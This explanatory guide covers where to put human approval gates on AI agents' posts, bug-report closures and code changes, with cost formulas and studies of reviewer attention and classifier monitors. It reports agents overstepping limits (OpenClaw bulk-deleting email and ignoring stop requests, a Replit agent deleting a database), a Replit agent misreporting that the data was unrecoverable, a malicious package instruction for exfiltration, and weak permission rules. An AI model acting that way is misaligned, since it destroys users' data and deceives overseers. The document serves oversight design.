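# Human review of AI agent output in a pilot: which posts, bug reports and code changes need approval first

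## What an approval gate is and what a pilot has to decide

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over several steps. It can open files, run commands, and search and change a company's records, while a chatbot only answers questions. An approval gate is a point where an agent's output waits until a named person accepts it. Until then, a post stays off the website, a bug report stays open and new code stays out of the product.

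A pilot is a limited trial on real work, with a fixed scope, an end date and a decision at the end. The team has to place its approval gates before the agents start, because agents can now change the systems that customers see. WordPress.com, a website host, at first let agents only read its customers' sites. In March 2026 it added 19 operations that let them create and change posts, pages, comments and other content, according to The Next Web's *WordPress.com lets AI agents write, publish, and manage your site* (2026). Earlier coding assistants suggested a line for a developer to accept or reject, but an agent can propose a change, alter settings and push code with nobody looking at each step, according to GitLab's *How to govern agentic AI, MCPs, and AI code assistants* (2026).

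The example is a fictional firm that sells web-based invoicing software to small businesses, runs a company blog and takes bug reports from its customers. Each week its agents draft 20 posts, sort 150 bug reports (proposing to close 40 of them) and prepare 30 code changes. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

### A post, from draft to publication

Someone in marketing asks the agent for a post about a new way to export invoices. The agent reads the product notes and a few older posts, writes the text and saves it on the website as a draft, which visitors cannot see. A colleague reads the draft, corrects it and publishes it. On WordPress.com, an agent's new posts start as drafts by default, and the agent describes each change and asks for confirmation before making it.

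A post first affects people outside the team when it is published. Visitors can read it at once, and it may also go out by email. Jetpack, an add-on for WordPress sites, emails subscribers when a site publishes a new post but not when the site later updates it. If the post gave the wrong price, a correction an hour later would fix the website, but subscribers who read only the email would not see it.

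Edits to a public post have no draft stage. WordPress.com warns users that these changes will be visible immediately, so the approval gate has to come before the edit. Deleted posts can be recovered for 30 days, but deleted categories and tags are permanently lost. A team that considers only the publish button will overlook these edits and deletions.

### A bug report, from arrival to closure

A bug report is a message that something in the software does not work. Teams keep these reports in a tracker, a shared list in which each report has a status, labels and a comment thread. Triage means labelling and prioritising incoming reports, matching duplicates, and assigning or closing reports. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, wants its teams to give every defect a severity so that they don't miss critical ones (*Triage for Bugzilla*). In Mozilla's tracker, a report starts as unconfirmed,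 then becomes new when somebody confirms it, assigned when it has an owner, and finally resolved. It is reopened if the resolution turns out to be wrong.

Suppose a customer writes that exported invoices show the wrong date. The firm's agent reads the report, searches for earlier reports of the same fault, and sets a label and a priority. Some agents also investigate and fix bugs. Phillips's *How we built a software factory* describes the agents that handle reports for Astro, a tool for building websites. One reproduces the fault, the next looks for its cause, another checks the tests and documentation to see whether the behaviour is a bug, and the last writes a fix. The Astro team gave each step to a separate agent because a language model tends to force a solution even when there may be no bug.

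Customers rarely notice labels and priorities, although a wrong priority can leave one of them waiting. The agent first directly affects people outside the team when it comments on a report or closes it. GitHub, where many teams keep their code and bug reports, automatically subscribes the person who opened a report and anyone who commented on it, so they hear about what happens next, according to its *About notifications* page. The firm's agents propose 40 closures a week, and from each one a customer would learn that the firm considers the matter finished.

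The team behind Next.js, a widely used framework for building websites, put its approval gate just before the closing of a bug report. Hernanz (2026), in *How we closed 1,500 GitHub issues in one month*, describes an agent that worked through the project's backlog, which stood at 2,244 open reports on August 10, 2026. The agent spent an average of 30 minutes on each report, searching old code changes and trying to reproduce the fault. It could not comment on reports or close them, so it put its findings in a queue, where the maintainers (the people who run the project) read the evidence and decided. After each closure, an automatic comment told the reporter how to ask for reopening within 14 days.

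Astro's pipeline affects people outside the team much earlier. When the agents find a fix, the pipeline posts the findings and a trial version of the software to the public report. The reporter can install that version, and the pipeline proposes a code change to the team only after the reporter confirms the fix. An outsider may therefore run the agents' code before any maintainer has reviewed it.

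### A code change, from pull request to deployment

Programmers keep a product's code in a repository, a shared store that records every change. To fix the invoice date, the agent works on a separate copy, called a branch. It then opens a pull request, a proposed code change shown for review before it joins the shared code. According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, a reviewer sees a description of the change, the lines that differ, the discussion and the results of automated checks. Many of those checks are tests, small programs that run the code and compare the result with the right answer. One test might export an invoice and check its date.

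Even automated tests may need a person's approval before they run. GitHub treats its own agent, Copilot, like an outside contributor to an open-source project, and the automated jobs on Copilot's pull requests do not start until somebody clicks a button to approve them. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that those jobs may have access to secrets and to permissions over the repository. The wait also delays the agent, which cannot find out whether its code works until the jobs run. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to turn off the approval requirement.

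At the review step, in repositories that require approvals, the person who gave Copilot the task cannot approve the result, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. A firm with a single programmer would therefore have nobody left to approve it. Since September 2026, a team can also let Copilot's review service submit approvals that count towards the requirement, as GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The setting is off by default. A team that turns it on and requires only one approval no longer has an approval gate at that step, because no named person has to accept the change.

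After approval, somebody merges the pull request, which adds the change to the shared code. Most code changes have no effect outside the team until deployment, when the firm installs the new version in production (the live systems and data that customers depend on).

Firms differ in what happens between merging a change and deploying it. AWS's *What is Continuous Delivery?* distinguishes continuous delivery, in which software builds and tests each change automatically and a person then approves the release, from continuous deployment, which has no such approval. In a firm that practises continuous deployment, the person who approves and merges the pull request is the last one who can stop the change before release.

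### Four arrangements for review

A person can intervene at several points along these paths or not at all. Each task in the pilot needs one of four arrangements, and the choice depends mostly on how much harm a mistake would do.

The tightest gate is approval of every action. The agent stops before each step and shows a permission prompt, a request to approve one action such as a single command. *Agent tool governance* describes a trial version of this from GitLab, a competitor of GitHub. It sorts an agent's tools into those that read, write and delete. By default, the reading tools run freely, and the others pause at a card that describes the action and has approve and reject buttons. After a rejection, the agent may look for another way to do the same thing, so the person may have to refuse more than once.

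Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works in a similar way in its Manual mode. Before it runs a project's tests, for instance, it shows the command and waits for an answer. One hurried keystroke can remove many later prompts, either by saving a lasting rule for that kind of command or by switching to auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the person's place. Recent versions start in auto mode in ordinary terminal sessions, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. A team that installs Claude Code and expects to approve every action should check which mode the program is in.

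In output review, the agent works without interruption until it has a finished output for a person to approve, such as a draft post, a proposed closure or a whole code change. The Next.js maintainers reviewed closures this way. They read the agent's summary and checked its sources, but did not approve each command in a half-hour investigation. The weakness is that the reviewer judges only what the agent hands over. If the firm's agent copied customer data somewhere while fixing the invoice date, the finished code change might show no trace of it.

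With sampled checks, outputs take effect without approval and a person later reviews a random share of them. The firm could let its agents label all 150 bug reports and have a colleague check 15 each week. This requires a record of what the agents did, such as the activity log WordPress.com keeps of each action. Sampled checks cannot prevent the errors they find, but they let the team estimate how common errors are.

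That estimate depends on drawing the sample at random. By September 4, 2026, 1,462 Next.js reports had been closed, including some outside the agent's review, and three of them were open again on that date. Hernanz takes this as a sign that most of the decisions were right. It is some evidence, but a report reopens only if somebody notices the closure, disagrees and replies, and the 14 days had not yet run out for the latest closures. A random sample would also turn up wrong closures that nobody complained about.

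In the last arrangement, there is no routine review, and a person looks only after a complaint or an alarm. Next.js has since moved its clearest cases to this arrangement, up to 25 closures a week. If the first agent's confidence that a report can be closed is at least 80 on its scale, a second agent searches for evidence that the report should stay open. If both recommend closing it, a separate program posts a comment and closes the report. Reporters can still have it reopened. Claude Code's auto mode also fits here, at least for the actions themselves, because a model reviews them.

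One project can use several arrangements at once. The Next.js team lets agents close some reports but requires human review of every code change before merging. A single task can also combine arrangements. The agent that fixes the invoice date might run its commands in an isolated environment without routine review, then wait for approval of the finished pull request.

### Enforced gates and instructed gates

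In February 2026 Summer Yue asked an AI agent named OpenClaw to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, a step in which the software shortens the record of a long session so that the model can continue. Compaction removed her instruction, and the agent began deleting her email in bulk. It kept deleting after she messaged it to stop, and she had to run to the computer to end it. Willison (2026) reproduced her account on his weblog.

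Yue's gate was only a sentence in the agent's instructions. Once that sentence was gone, nothing prevented the agent from deleting email, because its mailbox access included permission to delete. An instructed gate like this works only while the model has the instruction and follows it. An enforced gate is software outside the model that blocks the action even if the model attempts it. Anthropic makes the same distinction in Claude Code's documentation, where permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", while written instructions affect only what the model attempts.

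For posts, an enforced gate can be as simple as the right kind of account. *Roles and Capabilities* specifies that a WordPress user with the Contributor role can write posts but not publish them. If the firm's agent has a Contributor account, it can't publish a draft even if it loses or misunderstands an instruction. An agent with an Editor account and instructions to wait for approval might behave the same way for months, and the team would discover the difference only when it published a post without approval.

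For bug reports and code, the agent can propose a change and a separate program can make it. GitHub's agentic workflows, a system for running agents on repository tasks, work this way. The agent has read access and no passwords, and a separate job with its own permissions applies only the kinds of change that the team has declared in advance. That job limits which changes can be made, but it is an approval gate only if it also waits for a person to approve them.

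Some gates are harder to classify, such as the confirmation that WordPress.com's agents ask for before making a change. Anthropic's *WordPress*, a page about connecting its model Claude to such sites, mentions that owners choose whether the agent asks before every change or goes ahead on its own. If the website blocks any change that nobody has confirmed, the gate is enforced. If it relies on the agent to ask, the owner is in roughly the same position as Yue. A team can test this by telling the agent to make a harmless change without asking and seeing whether it goes through.

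An enforcement rule can also block less than its name suggests. A Claude Code rule against "git push", the command that sends code to the shared repository, does not match the same command with an extra option in the middle. Anthropic warns that such rules are not a security boundary, so the agent's wider permissions have to block what the rules miss. Each point on a path also needs its own mechanism. For example, requiring approval on pull requests does not stop an agent from commenting on a customer's bug report.

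In its *AI-Assisted Development Playbook*, GitLab advises its engineers to put rules into automated checks instead of natural-language instructions, and claims that one such check catches more bugs than a thousand lines of instructions. The ratio is rhetorical rather than measured, but the advice is sound. Instructions are still useful for tone, house style and telling the agent when to ask, but they are a poor choice as the only safeguard against a draft going public.

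### The decisions in front of the firm

The number of approvals the fictional firm has to make depends on which arrangement it chooses. If a person approves every post, every proposed closure and every code change, the firm has 20 + 40 + 30 = 90 approvals to make each week. If it also holds back the labels and priorities on the other 110 bug reports, the number rises to 200. Approving every action would require far more. If each code change involved ten commands that need a permission prompt (also an invented figure), the 30 changes alone would produce 300 prompts a week.

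Before the pilot begins, the firm goes through each path step by step to find the first point where a mistake would affect someone outside the firm. It then picks an arrangement for the steps that lead there. Where it wants a gate, it names an approver and checks that the software will hold the output back. It also decides what to record, because on the end date it will have to say which of those 90 weekly approvals were worth making.

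## Sorting tasks by what a mistake would cost

Requiring approval is worthwhile if it prevents more loss than it costs. The invoicing firm can estimate both amounts before its pilot starts by asking five questions about each task. It should ask about tasks rather than agents because one agent may do both harmless tasks, such as setting a label, and riskier ones, such as emailing a customer.

### Five questions about each task

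One way to sort tasks is by whether a mistake can be undone and who can undo it. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for entrepreneurs. The agent falsely told him that nobody could restore it, but Replit's saved copies of earlier states reversed the damage, according to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* A team should therefore test the undo itself before the pilot and write down who can perform it. If only the website host can restore a deleted page, the team has to wait for the host's support desk to answer. Bank transfers and actions outside a company's own systems are even harder to reverse, Devvret Rishi of the security company Rubrik told IT Brew.

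How much harm a mistake does also depends on who sees its effect before somebody undoes it. A colleague can correct a wrong label in seconds, and probably only colleagues saw it. Reopening a wrongly closed report is just as quick, but the customer has already received the email about it. A wrong price in a post can do more harm, because taking the post down does not cancel sales made at that price. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), likewise treats a change as hard to reverse if it triggers obligations such as a contract.

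An error keeps costing money until someone finds it, and some errors are harder to notice than others. Somebody will probably complain about a wrong price within a day. But a report wrongly marked as low priority may sit in the tracker for months, and a customer whose report the firm closed by mistake may move to a competitor without complaining.

The agent's error rate is the hardest thing to know at the start, so the firm has to guess it and later replace the guess with a figure from the pilot's own records. Until then, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers two warning signs: the agent has low confidence that it has understood the request, or it is doing something it has not done before in that setting. The second sign is safer to rely on, since Replit's agent was wrong about the restore and showed no doubt.

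Finally, a review takes up the reviewer's time and, less obviously, delays the output. A customer with an urgent fault could wait from Friday evening until Monday for somebody to approve a label.

### When approval pays

Four quantities turn the answers into a rule:

- p is the chance that an output contains a serious error.
- d is the catch rate, the share of serious errors that the reviewer stops.
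- L is the loss that catching an error first avoids.
- c is the cost of one review, including the delay.

Without a gate, the firm expects to lose p × L on each output. With a gate, it pays c every time and still loses p × (1 − d) × L, because the reviewer misses some errors. The gate is the cheaper choice when

p × d × L > c.

L excludes any cost the firm would have to pay even if a reviewer caught the mistake. If a bad post costs 5,200 dollars in refunds and staff time, and 200 of that is for rewriting the post, L is 5,000 dollars. The answers to the questions about undoing a mistake, who sees it and noticing it all affect L.

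Factories face the same choice with parts from suppliers. In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), the quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming divided the cost of inspecting one piece by the cost of accepting a defective one. Inspecting every piece is cheaper than inspecting none only if the share of defective pieces is above that ratio (Baudin 2017). In the notation used here, and assuming a perfect inspector, that condition is p > c / L.

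According to SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material*, Deming's rule assumes that the factory tests its finished product before shipping and that a defective part always makes the product fail that test. A missed defect therefore costs the factory a repair before shipping. No such test catches a wrongly closed bug report before it reaches the customer, so the firm has to include the customer's reaction in L. Deming also assumed a single kind of part, so for agents the rule works only on a group of outputs with roughly the same risk.

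### Three worked cases

All the inputs below are fictional, and review time costs 1 dollar a minute.

| Task | p | d | L | p × d × L | c | Gate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a label | 0.05 | 0.8 | $2 | $0.08 | $0.50 | No |
| Closing a report | 0.03 | 0.8 | $200 | $4.80 | $3 | Yes, narrowly |
| Publishing a post | 0.04 | 0.7 | $5,000 | $140 | $15 | Yes |

Reviewing all 150 labels a week would cost 75 dollars and prevent 12 dollars of loss. Even a perfect reviewer would save only 10 cents a label, while each review costs 50 cents. Review would be worth its cost if the agent got more than 31% of labels wrong, or if the loss from a wrong label (L) were more than 12.50 dollars. Only the second is plausible, because a wrong label that leaves a customer unable to send invoices for a day would easily cost more than that. The firm should therefore treat labels on such reports as a separate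 task.

A modest change in any input would reverse the conclusion for closures. The gate costs more than it saves if the agent errs in fewer than 1.9% of closures, if L is below 125 dollars, if a review takes longer than 4.8 minutes, or if the reviewer catches less than half of the errors. The catch rate is the most worrying input, because in an Anthropic study reported by Willison, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a dangerous command planted among their permission prompts. Reading evidence about a bug is a different task, but if reviewers caught errors at that rate, the gate would save 82 cents for every 3 dollars spent.

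Even at that catch rate, requiring approval for posts saves 27.20 dollars and costs 15. The error rate would have to fall below 0.43% before approval cost more than it saved. As before, a lower L could change the result. Approval would not be worthwhile if L were under about 536 dollars, as it probably is for a spelling correction to an old post that nobody receives by email.

The narrow case also shows why grouping matters. Suppose 30 of the 40 weekly closures are duplicates, where the agent errs 1% of the time, and the other 10 are reports it could not reproduce, where it errs 9% of the time. The average error rate is still 3%, but approval saves an average of 1.60 dollars per duplicate, less than the 3 dollars it costs, and 14.40 dollars for each of the others. If the firm requires approval for only those 10, its net gain rises from 72 to 114 dollars a week and the reviewer's work falls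 from two hours to 30 minutes.

A firm can also lower L instead of paying for reviews. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC suggested to IT Brew that a fixed script, not the agent, should carry out critical steps and write an "undo file" recording the original state. If an easy way to reopen reports halved the loss from a wrong closure to 100 dollars, the gate would save 2.40 dollars, less than it costs.

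### Where the arithmetic misleads

L counts only the firm's own losses unless the firm decides otherwise. Wrongly closing a bug report may cost the firm 200 dollars in support time while the customer pays a penalty for a misdated invoice. The customer never agreed to that risk, so L should include the full penalty. Some harms can't sensibly be priced. If a post might reveal which customers are behind on their bills, a person should read it regardless of the calculation.

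Rare disasters are hard to estimate from a pilot. If one post in 10,000 would cost the firm a million dollars, that adds 100 dollars of expected loss to every post. But a twelve-week pilot that produces only 240 posts has about a 2% chance of including such a post, so an estimate from its records would most likely put the risk at zero. Expected loss is also a poor guide for a small firm that one such loss would bankrupt. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models how often people should confirm the steps of a long task, counting only the time involved. Its proposals for future work include mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, whatever the system's estimated accuracy. The firm can do this now by listing the few actions that could ruin it and requiring approval for each, without calculating its expected loss.

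If a law or a customer's contract requires a named person to approve something, that person approves it. The firm shouldn't enter the likely fine as L and conclude that breaking the rule is cheaper.

Small steps can also add up to a serious loss. Say the agent marks a report as a duplicate, a scheduled job closes all duplicates, and another job deletes the attachments of closed reports after a month. No single step seems harmful enough to need approval, but together they can destroy the only copy of the faulty invoice. IMDA gives a supply chain example, in which an agent invents an inventory figure and later steps order far too much or too little stock. The remedy is to apply the rule to the whole chain, based on the loss at its end, and to require approval before the first step that nobody can undo. Asking a person after that step is "notification rather than control", in the words of *From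 Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026).

The formula also treats each approval as independent of the others. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes two guards for the same coding agent, one that asks its reviewer for approval five times and another that asks hundreds of times. By the three-hundredth request, the second reviewer is tired and approves a malicious action out of habit. A gate on labels would therefore cost the firm more than the 50 cents wasted on each review. If the extra approvals lowered the catch rate on closures from 0.8 to 0.45, the closure gate would save only 2.70 dollars and would no longer be worth its cost either.

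### What published guidance would gate

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes lists of software risks, uses the term "excessive agency" for agents with more functions, permissions or autonomy than their job needs. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* recommends that a person approve high-impact actions before they happen. For example, an application that writes and posts social media content should include the approval step in the "post" operation itself. This agrees with the conclusion on blog posts and means the software enforces the approval.

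OWASP moved excessive agency from sixth place to third in its 2026 list. Practitioners' votes made up three quarters of that ranking and records of real incidents the rest, according to ReversingLabs, a security company. The advice itself changed little, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) by Citadelo, another security firm. The term "high-impact" is still open to interpretation, and Citadelo's own checklist uses five verbs instead: sending, deleting, paying, deploying code and changing permissions. A list like that is easy to apply but too blunt, because it would require a person to approve every automatic "we have received your report" message.

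IMDA recommends approval for high-stakes actions, for irreversible ones such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments, and for actions beyond limits that users set. Closing a report sends the customer a message, so a firm that followed this advice literally would require approval for all 40 closures without considering the narrow margin. IMDA also recommends that a person review unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside its work. A firm that applies the p × d × L rule only to types of task will miss such cases, because their p is much higher than the p for their type.

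The framework includes a worked example from Dayos, a company that sells AI automation and uses an agent for its own internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step:

- Password resets, access requests and similar work, 60% of the total, go to the agent alone, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks.
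- For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it.
- The last 10%, including security changes and the release of new software, stay with people.

The formula cannot identify that last group, because it only compares having a gate with having none. In the blog post example, the reviewer still misses 30% of serious errors, which leaves an expected loss of 60 dollars a post. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the firm's human writers get wrong, and the firm should compare the two before it lets an agent write posts at all. A weakness of the Dayos scheme is that it counts password resets as fully reversible. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, a second reset won't retrieve whatever the impostor copied in between.

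Government cybersecurity agencies are stricter. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Even within those tasks, it advises that a person approve any action where an error could do serious damage, such as resetting systems, sending data outside the network or deleting critical records, and any request to delete logs. Read literally, this advice rules out using an agent for a post that could cost the firm 5,000 dollars. But an agent that can only save drafts arguably does low-risk work, because a colleague takes the risky step of publishing. The agencies also insist that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide what needs approval, so the firm should fill in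 the table itself.

None of these lists accounts for the reviewer's time, although their publishers know that it is limited. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that approving each action becomes impossible as agents take on longer tasks. The lists are good at identifying irreversible actions but poor at settling close cases, where the formula is more useful. The firm should start with the lists, require approval for any action that is both irreversible and serious, and use the formula for everything else.

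### Judging outcomes instead of actions

Some practitioners think this whole effort is misdirected. In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, a technology executive at the networking company Extreme Networks argues that people should evaluate outcomes and whether the system stayed within its limits, because repeated approval turns into a meaningless click. His example is an agent that repairs a network fault at 2 a.m. within a set policy, and a person reads the summary in the morning. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that security teams add another gate when what they need is faster feedback on failures. He argues that an agent's behaviour is new on every run, so nobody can approve it in advance.

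They are right about labels and most of what an agent does while it works, and the arithmetic supports this. The network repair also fits their case, because waiting for approval would leave the network down all night, which makes c very large, and an engineer can usually restore the old settings. An email to subscribers can wait for approval and can't be unsent, so reviewing its outcome the next morning is too late to prevent any loss. Maccherone's point about new behaviour is a good argument against blanket permission, but it doesn't apply to a draft post, because the text is fixed by the time a colleague reads it.

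Reviewing only the results can also miss unintended changes. In the TechRadar article's second story, a poorly built agent repairs the same fault but makes three other changes along the way, and the person reviewing it in the morning assumes that all is well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) claims more generally that reviewing outputs cannot reliably catch agents' errors, so people need to supervise the work as it runs. The firm's output reviews have the same weakness, though it matters less for a post, where nearly everything that can go wrong is in the text, than for a code change.

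The executive also recommends that agents start by making suggestions and gain freedom as they prove reliable. He too would have a person approve the posts in the first weeks of a pilot.

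## Making sure reviewers can catch mistakes

On the firm's figures, having a reviewer approve bug-report closures is worth the money only if the reviewer stops at least half of the wrong closures. Reviewers may stop far fewer. The largest test of this so far used permission prompts.

### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so an approval did no damage.

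Testers refused the command in 143 sessions (13.6%). The classifier that reviews actions in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the tester had approved. Testers stopped only 6 commands that the classifier let through, so adding their review after the classifier would have raised the total from 937 to 943.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue can explain that fall, but not why people approved about five in six dangerous commands while they were still fresh. Shorter sessions would therefore prevent only a small share of the mistaken approvals. More likely causes are habit and the prompt, which shows a command without explaining its effect.

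Figures from ordinary use fit that explanation. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. These figures don't measure how often users catch mistakes, since most prompts concern harmless commands that a careful reader would also approve, and a user may reject a plan simply because another approach looks better. But the gap suggests that people read plans more carefully than commands. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have also avoided prompts by bypassing the permission checks or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

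The company also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm the agent did in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users choose their own mode, so the two groups may do different work, and because rates among flagged sessions aren't the rates across all sessions.

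The experiment also has limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results when it made that product the default. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have read less carefully than a developer whose own database was at stake. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. The 89% also depends on which commands the test used. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. These limits probably don't reverse the result for single commands, because the gap between people and the classifier is so wide, but a firm shouldn't assume that its own reviewers will score 13.6% on blog posts.

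In his weblog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation. His example of a remaining danger is a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some files before running the tests, using a malicious tool that copies out all the data it can find. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

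The 11% of dangerous commands that the classifier misses matters over a whole pilot. Suppose that one of the 300 commands the firm's coding agents run each week is dangerous (an invented rate). Over twelve weeks, a person who performs like the testers would let through about ten of the twelve dangerous commands, and the classifier would let through one or two. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

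### A test in which people did better

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds each supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving things like purchases, messages and files. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve or reject every action stopped about 60% of this overreach, slightly more than an automated reviewer did in another group (about 54%).

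Several differences could explain why these people did so much better than Anthropic's testers. More than a third of the actions they saw were wrong, whereas each tester saw one dangerous command in a whole session, and people tend to stop looking for things they rarely find. Their session was also short, and they had practised on examples of spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, which are easier to judge than shell commands.

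The firm's closures resemble both tests. Wrong closures are rare, about one of the 40 each week, but the reviewer can understand them without reading code. The table applies the two studies' catch rates to error rates and losses invented for the firm.

| Catch rate | Who achieved it | Loss prevented per closure reviewed (cost $3) | Loss prevented per post reviewed (cost $15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts | $0.30 | $10 |
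| 13.6% | Anthropic's testers overall | $0.82 | $27.20 |
| 60% | Yan's participants | $3.60 | $120 |

Requiring approval for closures loses money if reviewers catch only 13.6% of the bad ones, as the earlier calculation showed, and saves only a little if they catch 60%. Requiring approval for posts looked safe in that calculation, but it would also lose money if reviewers caught only 5% of bad posts. Neither experiment measured how well people review finished posts or closures, so the firm has to measure that itself.

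### When code arrives faster than people can read it

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached the target in the tenth month. By then, it had labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. Total pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

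The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share approved without one stayed at about half. But the total number of pull requests tripled, so the number with a human comment still rose by roughly two thirds. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

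When a reviewer approves an agent's work without comment, a manager looking at the record can't tell whether the reviewer read it carefully and found no problems or just clicked "approve".

The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change did not rise, which is reassuring about sudden, obvious failures but is little evidence about other kinds of damage. A team reverts a change only after somebody notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides that undoing it is easier than repairing it. Reverts therefore miss security holes that nobody has found and code that works today but will be hard to modify next year. He and colleagues also found that bug fixes by the same developer were more common soon after an AI-authored change than after other changes. New features were more common too, which suggests that these developers were busier. The data can't show whether automated review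 now catches the mistakes people used to catch or whether people caught few in the first place.

Studies of public code projects disagree about whether reviewers are paying less attention. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests, 11,429 reviews in all. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But the agents' code may have improved, which would justify more approvals.

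Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found the opposite trend. More than half of the agent-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review, but by early 2026 this had dropped to about 14%, the same as for human-written ones. However, in 40.1% of cases the only person who examined an agent's pull request was the developer who had assigned the agent the work, compared with 21.5% for human-written code. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's code depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as an author checking their own work.

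Higher volume seems to reduce review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those with signs of it. For accounts that had at least 300 pull requests merged in one quarter, the rate fell below 30%. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines also fell, to 36% of the early-2024 rate for AI-assisted code and 46% for the rest. Part of that drop is because regular contributors were submitting far more code, and a longer change doesn't necessarily need more comments.

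*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company and interviews with 24. Among those who could compare with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews and 22% found it easier. Some 47% said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, and 19% said they did so less often. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), another survey, most reviewers reported more pull requests, and 60.7% considered low-effort AI-generated ones from newcomers a problem. Both surveys measured perceptions, not how many errors people missed.

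### Counting the firm's review hours

The firm can estimate its review workload before the pilot starts. Suppose a post takes 15 minutes to review, a closure takes 3 minutes and a code change takes 30 minutes. Each week the posts take 5 hours, the closures 2 hours and the code changes 15 hours, for a total of 22 hours. If the firm has 25 hours available, it has 3 hours to spare.

That margin is small. If a third of the code changes come back after corrections and need another 15 minutes each, these second reviews will take 2.5 hours and leave half an hour. The 25 hours are also a lot of review time. Newman and colleagues found that the median developer in their survey spent 6 to 10 hours a week on reviews, so the firm would need three or four people at that rate.

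Suppose the agents work well and the firm doubles their code changes to 60. The review load rises to 37 hours a week, and the backlog grows by 12 hours a week. By the end of a twelve-week pilot it would reach 144 hours, nearly six weeks of reviewing.

The firm might never see that backlog, because reviewers under pressure can keep the queue short by reading less. After the posts and closures, they have 18 hours left for code, so they could clear 60 changes by spending 18 minutes on each instead of 30. The firm's ordinary records would show output doubling at no cost, but not that reviewers were probably catching a smaller share of mistakes.

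The firm should limit the agents to 36 code changes a week, which is how many it can review in the 18 hours it has for code, until it finds more reviewers or decides that some changes don't need approval. The cap leaves some of the agents' capacity unused, but code that nobody has time to review is of little use in a pilot meant to test the quality of the agents' work.

### Setting up the reviews

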